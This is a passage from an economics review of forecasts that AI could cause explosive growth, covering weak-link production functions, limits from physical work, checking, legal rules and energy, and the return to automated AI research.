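Here η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Their inputs are 0.50, 0.04, 0.10 and an η of 2, which give growth of 18 percent. If extra consumption lost its value twice as fast, η would be 4 and growth would be 9 percent, so limited wants could slow growth without stopping it. Ford's argument is stronger for the transition, when workers might cut their spending before owners raised theirs, and firms might put off investing because they lacked customers.

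Some firms have invested heavily so far. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that capital spending by five companies is forecast to rise from $155 billion in 2022 to $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is nearly five times the 2022 figure, but only about 2 percent of US output. An economy on Korinek and Suh's path would invest 56 percent of its output, so most of the money would have to come from outside the technology industry.

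### Cyberattacks

In *Anthropic Promises to Send the Market for Anti-Virus Software Booming*, the economist Baker (2026) expects AI to make ransomware so easy that businesses and governments will have to spend enormous sums on defence. He compares this with spending on antivirus software, which nobody needed before the internet. Defenders can use AI too, and Baker suspects AI companies see defence as a large market for their products.

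In the growth formula, an attack that disables machines counts as extra depreciation. If attackers disabled 5 percent of all capital every year, an economy growing at 20 percent would slow to 15 percent, but one growing at 3.3 percent would start to shrink. Cyber damage is therefore a more serious objection if machines are expensive to reproduce. A single disaster, however large, would lower the level of output without permanently changing the growth rate. To stop explosive growth, the damage would have to grow along with the economy.

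### Land, energy and minerals

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that a small change in one assumption would overturn these forecasts. Capital alone can sustain growth forever only if doubling it at least doubles output. If any fixed input, such as land, also matters, doubling capital less than doubles output, and growth eventually slows.

That is correct, but it can take a long time. If land accounted for 5 percent of production, a capital stock that at first grew by 20 percent a year would still be growing by about 13 percent a year after doubling ten times. If land accounted for 20 percent, growth would have slowed to about 1 percent by then. The knife edge is a good reason to doubt infinite growth, but not fifteen years of very fast growth, unless land is much more important than it is now. Land could become that important, because a scarce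 input that nothing can replace takes a rising share of spending.

Minerals are a smaller obstacle than one might expect, because aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses and iron is plentiful. Copper itself would become harder to extract. *The AI industrial explosion* estimates that an economy ten times as large would have to use copper ore with about a third of today's metal content, which would take more than three times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Below a content of about 0.1 percent, copper atoms are locked into ordinary rock, and extracting them takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Gold may be a bigger problem. One commenter calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, although users would economise as prices rose.

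Oil would run short sooner. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves, so fast growth would require a switch to solar or nuclear power. Both currently need more capital than fossil fuels do, which would slow growth but not prevent it.

People usually expect the energy for this growth to come from sunlight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that people could use 100 times as much energy as today by capturing the sunlight on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts. This seems to assume perfect solar panels. Real ones convert about a fifth of the light, so they would have to cover at least 5 percent of the Earth's surface, roughly the area of North America. Cunningham's 102 billion AI workers, at 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, would use about eight times as much energy as the whole world does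 today. If energy use doubled every year along with output, it would reach 100 times today's level in less than seven years. To keep growing that fast, the economy would need more efficient machines, or energy from space, within a decade.

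## Finding the tasks that would still limit output

The same family of models can produce a forecast of half a percentage point of extra growth or a forecast that output will double every year. The two forecasts differ mainly in whether production still requires people to do some of the tasks. One formula covers both cases and everything in between, and it gives the last few tasks to be automated much more influence than the first ones.

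### The formula for weak links

The formula is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (α₁Y₁^ρ + α₂Y₂^ρ + … + αₙYₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output. Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task that the economy completes, and α₁ to αₙ are weights for the importance of each task, which add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution is σ, and ρ is only shorthand. "Constant" means σ stays the same however much of each task the economy completes.

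When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. If the economy stops doing any one task, output falls to zero. If it does a task in unlimited amounts, that task's term in the sum shrinks to zero because ρ is negative, and the remaining tasks set a ceiling on output.

An elasticity of 0.5 makes the arithmetic simple because ρ is then −1. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks and completes one unit of each, so output is 1. Machines then supply unlimited amounts of 50 tasks, but nobody changes jobs, so people still complete one unit of each of the other 50. The sum inside the brackets falls from 1 to 0.5, and output only doubles, to 1/0.5 = 2. With 90 unlimited tasks, output is 10, and with 99 it is 100.

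| Tasks in unlimited supply | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that people stay in their current tasks. If everyone whose task a machine took over could do the remaining tasks equally well, the middle column would read 4, 100 and 10,000. The real gain would be somewhere in between, because people can switch tasks but need time to retrain, as a programmer would to become an electrician.

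### Why the last tasks can look like a threshold

As in the accounting firm, each further task that machines take over adds more to output than the last. With σ at 0.5, if machines took over 5 of the 100 tasks every year, output would grow by about 5 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the tenth, 50 percent in the eighteenth and 100 percent in the nineteenth. In the twentieth year, the ceiling on output would disappear. The economy would seem to have crossed a threshold, even though machines had taken over tasks at the same pace throughout.

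If machines instead took over 5 percent of the *remaining* tasks each year, output would grow at a constant 5.3 percent a year. Much of the dispute between the two claims is about which pattern AI will follow. The first fits a general technology for which the last tasks are no harder than the others, while the second fits the case where each remaining task is harder to automate than the one before.

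### Automation since 1950

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), is the most detailed attempt to measure the pattern. They set σ at 0.3. Many studies have estimated how easily capital replaces labour, with an average of about 0.3 in one review, and Jones and Tonetti argue that σ, the equivalent figure for tasks, can't be higher than the one for capital and labour.

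They also point to computers. A chip holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computing equipment has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it got cheaper.

Official statistics supplied output, labour, capital and TFP for private business from 1950 to 2023, but they do not record which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and estimate how far firms had automated each one at roughly ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, and firms automated an average of 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks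 each year, which resembles the second pattern.

Jones and Tonetti then split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity, was about −0.1 percent a year for private business. Machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and with capital receiving 35 percent of income, this added about 1.3 points to annual TFP growth. Nearly all TFP growth since 1950 therefore came from using machines that improved faster than the people they replaced.

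Next, they calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but firms had never given them a new task after 1950. The old machine tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 percent. Because the machines' advantage is multiplied by that share when calculating growth, at least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared.

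The 87 percent figure is less certain than it looks. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' minimum advantage shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and hardly any growth depends on automation. Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimate the "weak link" in their results in their January version. They attributed essentially all TFP growth to new automation in that version, but according to Balsinde's summary of their February talk, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, automation contributes around half of growth. Jones and Tonetti released a newer version through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November, so the March figures given here may have changed. The general point that better machines help most when they spread to new tasks is much more certain than the 87 percent figure.

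### Unlimited software

Unlike Hulten's formula, the weak-link formula limits the gain from cheaper software. If the economy suddenly had unlimited amounts of everything that software now does, GDP would rise by about 2 percent (software's present share of GDP) with σ at 0.5, and by 0.9 percent with σ at 0.3.

The same calculation gives the 19 percent gain from automating all cognitive labour, if that labour earns a third of GDP and σ is 0.3. It assumes the replaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already doing it, GDP would rise by about 48 percent, an enormous but still one-time gain.

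The software example also assumes that software does a fixed set of tasks. With unlimited programming, firms would write programs to take over tasks that people do now, and each program would remove another weak link. The 2 percent figure is a good reason to doubt that perfect software alone would make the economy explode, but it is too low as a forecast of what AI programmers would be worth.

### Two simulations of the future

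Jones and Tonetti built a model that includes the spread of automation to new tasks. In it, output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They ran the model at two speeds.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
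| Growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Explosion after more than 75 years | Infinite income around 2060 |

In the slow simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In a talk by Jones in May, the fast simulation had become faster, with growth of 13 percent in 2040. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth lies between the two simulations.

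The model leaves out land and energy, so its equations stop making sense when income becomes infinite. Infinite income also requires machines to take over the last tasks. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth in both simulations eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. In the slow simulation, though, the paths with and without permanent human tasks are indistinguishable for 75 years. A forecaster who saw growth of 2.2 percent in the 2040s could not tell from it whether machines would ever take over the last tasks.

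A third case lies between these two, with the human share of tasks shrinking towards zero but never reaching it. Growth then explodes if

(*p* + *x*/(1 − σ)) / *g* > 1

where *p* is the yearly improvement of people (0.5 percent), *x* is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and *g* is the economy's initial growth, 3 percent including population growth. With *x* at 1.7 percent, the left side is 0.98. With the computer industry's 4 percent, it is 2.1. An *x* of 1.76 percent would be enough to push the slow simulation past 1, and ChatGPT's estimates are nowhere near that precise. The model is therefore a poor guide to whether growth would ever explode. It is a better guide to the speed, because so close to the boundary the acceleration would take generations either way.

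In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of a journal article, Jones (2026) discloses that he took leave from Stanford to become a paid employee of Anthropic, a company with an interest in the answer, on June 30, 2026. The January and March versions came out before he joined. The article suggests that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually removed almost all the weak links.

### Objections to the slow forecast

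Dominic Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), accepts the history but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect rapid AI progress. In the model, new ideas improve machines by the same factor at every task, but Coey expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where a breakthrough would pay most. That is reasonable, but companies had the same incentive after 1950, and the measured 1.7 percent a year already includes any effect it had. The objection holds only if AI makes such research more productive as well as more profitable.

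Coey also proposes that the model include digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI. They would relieve the shortage of people only at tasks they could do, so they would not help with a weak link that requires physical work. A third proposal, to let people and machines share a task, would weaken the slow forecast more. The model assumes that a person or a machine does each task alone, but in practice they often work together. If better equipment let nurses care for 3 percent more patients each year, an economy held back only by nursing could grow by 3 percent a year instead of 0.5 percent. Coey has not built a model with these changes, and concedes that it would take one to beat the existing model.

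The blogger behind Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones and Tonetti more about the facts than the theory. Most of their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect systems that transfer what they learn from one task to another. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person should arrive around 2030, and argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour.

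That goes too far, because the formula applies to energy as much as to nursing, and a scarce input with no good substitute would still limit output. But that limit could rise faster, because an economy can build power stations faster than it can raise and train people. The argument depends mostly on the forecast of robots by 2030, which is based mainly on the trend in how long a task AI can complete on a computer. The blog's author simply claims that the trend extends to physical tasks.

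Cunningham's objection, that a remaining human task means AGI has not arrived, is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth also explodes once machines do everything. If σ is below 1, both sides should accept that AI that does most tasks superbly will raise output only up to a ceiling, and that only AI that does every essential task removes the human part of that ceiling. Cognitive AGI would therefore not break the economy's pattern unless it also led to machines that could do the remaining tasks.

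The formula can't identify the essential tasks because a single σ treats every task as equally hard to do without, although an economy needs electricians more than it needs professional footballers. To judge a particular task, a forecaster can imagine that the number of people doing it stays fixed while the rest of the economy grows many times larger. The task is essential if this slows down other production, but not if buyers switch to a machine's version, since that would mean they only preferred a person.

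### Physical work

Growing food, laying cables and building chip factories are essential, and AI itself needs the last two. Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a renovated building as one example of work that people will probably do for decades. The electrician has to find out what earlier electricians did behind the walls, and no two buildings are the same.

Physical work may also be the hardest to automate. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easy to make machines play chess and do mathematics but hard to make them walk and handle objects, which people do without thinking. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's model of work after AGI. In Bara's example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. If the supply of computing grows by 22 percent a year, machines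 can take over all cognitive work after about 12 years but all physical work only after 92.

The gap of ten million and the growth rate are both rough guesses. If computing doubled every year, the wait to automate physical work would shrink from 92 years to 27. If the computing needed is finite, however large, physical work only delays full automation, but if even one essential task needs infinite computing, people keep a share of income permanently.

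Even then, human physical work need not prevent fast growth. Bara sets the elasticity between cognitive and physical work at 1. If computing grew by 22 percent a year and each kind of work contributed half of output, the economy would then grow by about 10 percent a year without robots. At an elasticity of 0.5, and with the same number of people doing physical work, output could never more than double. Forecasters therefore need to judge how far better planning and design can make up for a shortage of physical workers. For example, perfect software would help a contractor waste fewer hours and order the right parts, but someone would still have to pull the cable through the wall.

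Cheap general-purpose robots would remove this limit, but so far the evidence for them comes mostly from simulations. Firms can also change their methods so that the awkward task is no longer needed. Jones and Tonetti describe how farmers tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. Builders could similarly make wall sections in a factory with the wiring already inside, which would leave less work to do on site. This would help with new buildings long before it helped with old ones. Physical work is the strongest of the four candidates for a lasting weak link, because the economy needs it and present machines can't do most of it.

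### Checking what AI produces

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking whether AI's results are right will replace intelligence as the limit on growth. They reason that the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the result in seconds. They expect trouble with longer tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

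Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by first doing the routine parts of it, and firms are likely to automate those parts first. Experts who record what they know are also producing training data for their replacements. AI can be used to check AI, but two systems with the same blind spots will miss the same mistakes. The AI judge that was too lenient on freelance projects is an example of false confidence, though shared blind spots may not be the cause.

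This limit is tighter for some kinds of work than for others. Judges on the Remote Labor Index needed 11 minutes to check a project that takes 11.5 hours of work. If checking at that rate were the only human task left, the same number of working hours could cover about 60 times as many projects, or about 26 times as many accepted ones at the current success rate of 41 percent. That ceiling is too high to matter for many years. For a new drug or a bridge design, checking may take longer than the original work, so the ceiling would be low.

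A firm can also skip some checks. Suppose the owner of the accounting firm reviews one file in ten instead of all of them. The same 2,000 hours now cover 10,000 clients instead of 1,000, and fees rise from $600,000 to $6 million. If one file in 50 contains an error, 180 faulty files go out unnoticed. At $1,000 each, those errors cost $180,000, and the owner will gladly accept them. At $100,000 each, they cost $18 million, three times the firm's fees, but the owner may still accept them if the clients bear the loss.

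Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to make this choice, because the firm keeps the gain while others bear much of the risk. In the "Hollow Economy" they describe, measured output rises rapidly while hidden faults accumulate. The need for checking is therefore a weaker reason to expect low GDP growth, at least at first, than to expect that some of the growth will later prove to be worth less than it seemed.

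The losses could be large when other work depends on the faulty step. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, takes an example from a working paper by Jones and Tonetti. If machines become ten times as productive at tasks worth 1 percent of GDP, output rises by less than 1 percent, but it falls by 68 percent if they become a tenth as productive at the same tasks. The formula gives the second figure when σ is 0.2.

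Neely's real cases are milder. In November, a faulty router in Arkansas grounded flights across the United States. Days later, the system that calculates the weight and balance of Delta's aircraft failed, delaying more than 1,000 flights. Delta's crews got by because they still knew how to use manual methods, a fallback the formula does not allow for. Neely warns that such skills fade when automation works well.

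Checking would stop being a weak link wherever errors became rare enough to insure. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to take on liability for an AI's work in return for a fee. An insurer would still need to know how often the system fails, but it could estimate this from a sample instead of inspecting every file. In mathematics, software already checks proofs without people.

### Services that people want from people

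Customers might still prefer a person to cut their hair or teach their class, even if a machine could do it perfectly well. Jones suggests that people may go on valuing human art, music and sport. The product in professional sport is human performance, which no machine could supply.

The economist Diane Coyle, in an essay for the Bennett School of Public Policy, expects this kind of work to become the centre of the economy. In the mid-nineteenth century, a person had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, it took less than half a second of work. Electricity became indispensable, yet generating it now makes up only about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing makes up 0.5 percent. Coyle predicts that AGI's share of the economy will likewise shrink as its products become cheap, and that more of the value will lie in trust, relationships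 and handmade things.

Her prediction about shares follows from the formula whenever σ is below 1, and the falling income share of computers is another example. Its implications for growth depend on how willingly people accept the machine's version. GDP growth is roughly the average growth of the economy's parts, weighted by spending. Suppose people spend 20 percent of their money on human services, whose supply grows by 1 percent a year, and 80 percent on machine-made goods and services, whose supply grows by 30 percent. GDP then grows by about 24 percent.

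| Elasticity between human and machine services | Spending on human services after 11 years | GDP growth after 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 7% |
| 2 | 6% | 28% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, GDP growth would fall to about 2.5 percent after 17 years, close to the historical rate, even though factories would still produce 30 percent more every year. A preference could therefore hold down GDP growth without holding down production. This supports both Coyle's conclusion about the statistics and Cunningham's point that the output of everything else would keep doubling.

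Electricity is an imperfect precedent, however, because it left plenty of work that only people could do, and spending moved to that work. If AGI could also do physical work, the only human work left for spending to move to would be services where buyers insisted on a person. Nobody knows how much buyers would pay for that. They might not pay much, since people listen to recordings far more often than they hire musicians.

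Care is harder to classify. Jones and Tonetti's list of work likely to remain human includes helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class. Society can't do without either service, but it might need people to provide them because of the skills involved, the comfort of human company or parents' trust. Better machines would remove the first reason, but the other two would go away only if tastes changed, which might happen in a generation that grew up with capable machines.

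Human services of this kind are unlikely to stop factories from building more factories. Bayesian Investor makes roughly this argument about dementia care and sport, which people could keep doing without limiting industrial expansion. Care could limit production if it frees people to do other essential work, as kindergartens do for parents, but after full automation no production would depend on those parents.

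### Work the law reserves for people

A legal requirement can make a person essential even when a machine does the work better. If every set of accounts needs an accountant's signature, the elasticity of substitution between signatures and software is zero for as long as the rule lasts, however good or cheap the software becomes.

How tightly a rule limits output depends on what it requires. If the owner of the accounting firm only had to spend two minutes signing each file instead of reviewing it, the limit would rise from 1,000 clients a year to 60,000. A regulator who wanted to preserve real human judgement would have to specify how long a review must take or how it must be done, and check that people complied.

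Some rules require a human because only people had the necessary skill, and evidence that a machine makes fewer errors would weaken the case for them. Others exist so that an injured client has someone to sue. An insurer who accepted liability could meet that need without a human signature. Still others reflect a belief about who should hold power. People may want a human judge even if software reaches the same verdicts, and a test of accuracy would not settle whether a human should decide.

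A legislature can remove any of these requirements with a vote, so reserved work stays essential only as long as lawmakers choose to keep it reserved. As machines improve, keeping the rules blocks more output. A country that keeps them could also lose production to one that drops them, though this applies much more to accounting and drug research than to courts or kindergartens. Over the next ten years, such rules may limit growth as firmly as a shortage of electricians. But they are the weakest of the four limits on what AGI could eventually do, because removing them requires no new technology.

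## Judging whether automated research would speed up growth

New technology could remove most of the other weak links. For example, a robot that could rewire an old house would relieve a shortage of electricians, but someone has to invent it first. AI might do part of the inventing, so economists treat research separately from other work.

When AI makes bookkeeping cheaper, output rises once, but when it makes research cheaper, the resulting technology, including better AI, makes further research cheaper too. This loop already exists, since engineers have long used computers to design computers, yet growth in rich countries has stayed near 2 percent. Automated research would break that pattern only if the loop became strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

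### The idea production function

Charles Jones published the standard equation for this problem in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, both start from it. Written as a growth rate, it is

growth of technology = δ × R^λ / A^β

R is research effort, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant. The exponent λ on research effort, in the top of the fraction, is at most 1 because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The bottom of the fraction reflects ideas getting harder to find. If its exponent β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate unless research effort rises.

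Ideas have become much harder to find. Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation essay, that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. The human population can't grow much faster than that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that worldwide research effort is growing by less than 5 percent a year, but that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humans'.

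### The condition for acceleration

Suppose that AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips, C, and that A measures how much research each chip can do. Research effort is then C × A, and the equation becomes

growth of technology = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the number of times technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. This follows from the first equation, in which growth stays constant only if R^λ and A^β rise by the same factor, so each doubling of R must come with λ/β doublings of A. Progress therefore accelerates if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles what the automated researchers can do.

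Two such companies might each double their cumulative research effort in the first year. At one company the return is 1.5, so by the end of the year its AI researchers work 2.8 times as fast. The next doubling takes twice as much work, which they finish in 8.5 months. At the other the return is 0.5, so its researchers become only 1.4 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 17 months.

| Doubling of research effort | Months (return 1.5) | Speed afterwards | Months (return 0.5) | Speed afterwards |
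|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 2.8 | 12 | 1.4 |
| Second | 8.5 | 8 | 17 | 2 |
| Third | 6 | 23 | 24 | 2.8 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 64 | 34 | 4 |

With a return of 1.5, the doubling times never add up to more than 41 months, however many doublings the company completes, so the equation predicts infinitely fast research at 41 months. With a return of 0.5, the researchers keep improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

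The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that the prediction of infinite ability comes from treating the loop as continuous. A real company has to design, train and test each new system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He proves that ability can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. By the tenth doubling, the company with the higher return would have 16 days to design, train and test a new system. Ord considers it plausible that progress would accelerate until the rounds could get no shorter, continue at a very fast but constant growth rate, and eventually level off.

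This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of a literal singularity, but a much weaker reason to expect ordinary growth. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into each year. Ord also points out that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because the return may change later.

### Estimates of the return to AI research

The conventional test compares how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research effort behind them has grown, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* made this comparison in 2025 and concluded that AI software probably improved faster than research effort grew, which implies a return above 1.

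Tadepalli objects that a single return treats numbers as a substitute for talent, as if enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the person who led the development of the first GPT models. His own model requires fast enough improvement in both efficiency (the amount of research a chip does on tasks AI can already handle) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

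For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the computing needed for a given result falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of their logarithmic growth rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For capability, he uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, on the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. He estimates that each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the remaining human research work. The return on capability is 3.45, far above the threshold.

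Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations that varied the inputs across published estimates. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, and the wide range of efficiency estimates is enough to justify the warning. His four sources put the yearly improvement between 1.1-fold and 3.2-fold, which would put the return between 0.1 and 1.4. He calculates that knowing the yearly improvement would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

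Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead whether the AI of 2026 already helps enough to keep the loop going. They set the return to research at exactly 1 and measure AI with Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The index rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, so each point has to make research about 15 percent more productive to sustain the loop. In early 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A Claude model from 2026 scores 16 points higher on the index than one from that time, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out at 9 percent a point, short of the 15 percent needed.

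Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. On these figures, the loop has at most a little over half the strength it needs, though it appears to be getting stronger. This is compatible with Tadepalli's result because that result is about where the trends lead if they continue. Both calculations put the return to research so close to 1 that a modest error in the data would change the conclusion.

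### What AI companies report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers research tasks that the company's staff handed to AI agents. OpenAI estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models. Researchers presumably hand over the tasks they think AI can do, so the rates for all research would be lower. The company evidently finds the help valuable, since the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

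Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives a broader measure. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its research and development into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and had its own models rate how far AI had taken it over. On this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Infobae, citing a securities filing, reports that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, so writing the code evidently differs from leading the research.

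Under the weak-link formula, with Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, unlimited AI that did 26 percent of the tasks without human help would let the same staff produce at most about twice as much research. At 90 percent, the maximum would be about 370 times as much. The current 26 percent therefore matters less than how long the share keeps rising at this speed.

Other evidence concerns the pace of AI progress. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. In November, OpenAI published its record of this loss on its own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) calculates from that record that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of a training run, would suggest a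 slowdown. Predicting one company's code is very different from producing goods, but the change is large, and most of the data behind the estimates of the return predate it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in AI's capabilities to better algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he discloses that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of the computing used to train them have typically been too high. Outside researchers usually credit algorithms with any improvement that computing does not explain. If they overestimated the growth in computing, they underestimated the progress in algorithms, and the return may be higher than they thought.

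But research effort has grown too, so faster progress does not prove that the return is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July statement that the share of its research computing used by internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. An increase like that could speed up progress for a while even at a return of 0.5.

### What could stall the loop in AI research

Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it both to test ideas and to run AI assistants. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If a company's stock of chips were fixed, a million automated researchers there would have to share it.

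Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power used for experiments. If that computing power counted for half of research effort and stayed fixed, his efficiency return of 1.07 would fall to about 0.53, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up. Better-designed experiments could make up for some of the shortage, but nobody knows how much. Cunningham and colleagues call the results of one attempt to measure this inconclusive.

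Many algorithmic improvements also help mainly in very large models, so a company that could not add chips would gain little from discovering more of them. Cunningham and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that researchers may have found such improvements because they expected to have more computing power every year. If the supply were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for improvements that don't depend on very large models.

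A third possibility is that AI improves only some parts of the process. Suppose two steps of training each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them need almost no computing. Efficiency doubles, and then the gains stop until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". A growth spurt could look just like the start of an explosion while it lasted, so the recent fall in OpenAI's loss is consistent with either.

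Some research tasks may also still need humans, especially deciding what is worth trying, but this limit seems to be loosening. In a comparison by Anthropic that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a model's decisions about AI research beat those of human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for 2025 models. Choosing a good direction over several years depends partly on making good individual decisions, though they don't guarantee it.

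### From AI software to the whole economy

AI could improve its own software at an accelerating rate without much effect on GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which raise output elsewhere. This feedback loop requires only narrow abilities. AI might improve ever faster at work that a computer can check, such as the mathematical proofs of 2026, but barely improve at running a building site. For the loop to affect the wider economy, the gains would have to carry over to broad abilities, and people would have to build enough chips and robots to use those abilities.

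Higher output could then pay for more chips, which would strengthen the loop. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates a chance of about 50 percent that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. The estimate is 65 percent for a loop through better chip technology and 80 percent for one through producing more chips. All three figures are subjective. The two chip loops would be slower, because a company can change an algorithm in a day but needs years to build a chip factory.

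*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the loops in one model. Progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two effects together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, which is a demanding assumption. Jones and Tonetti's simulations also include automated research, but automation is slower and the explosion takes decades.

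The essay from the Foundation for American Innovation argues that automated research would not lead to explosive growth, because falling research productivity would make any acceleration temporary and rapid progress in one industry does not add up to rapid progress everywhere. A better way of making pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers, and once people have had enough pizza, further improvements to it add little. On this view, AI would speed up growth for a time, perhaps dramatically, before growth settled at a steady rate higher than before but not explosive.

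Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth can explode even while ideas get harder to find. They use a return to research of 0.32 for the economy as a whole, based on the work of Bloom and colleagues. Suppose output doubles, and the economy then doubles both its capital, including AI workers, and its research effort. If capital's exponent in the production function is 0.68, doubling capital multiplies output by 1.60 and doubling research effort multiplies it by 1.25. Together they double output again, so growth accelerates at any higher exponent.

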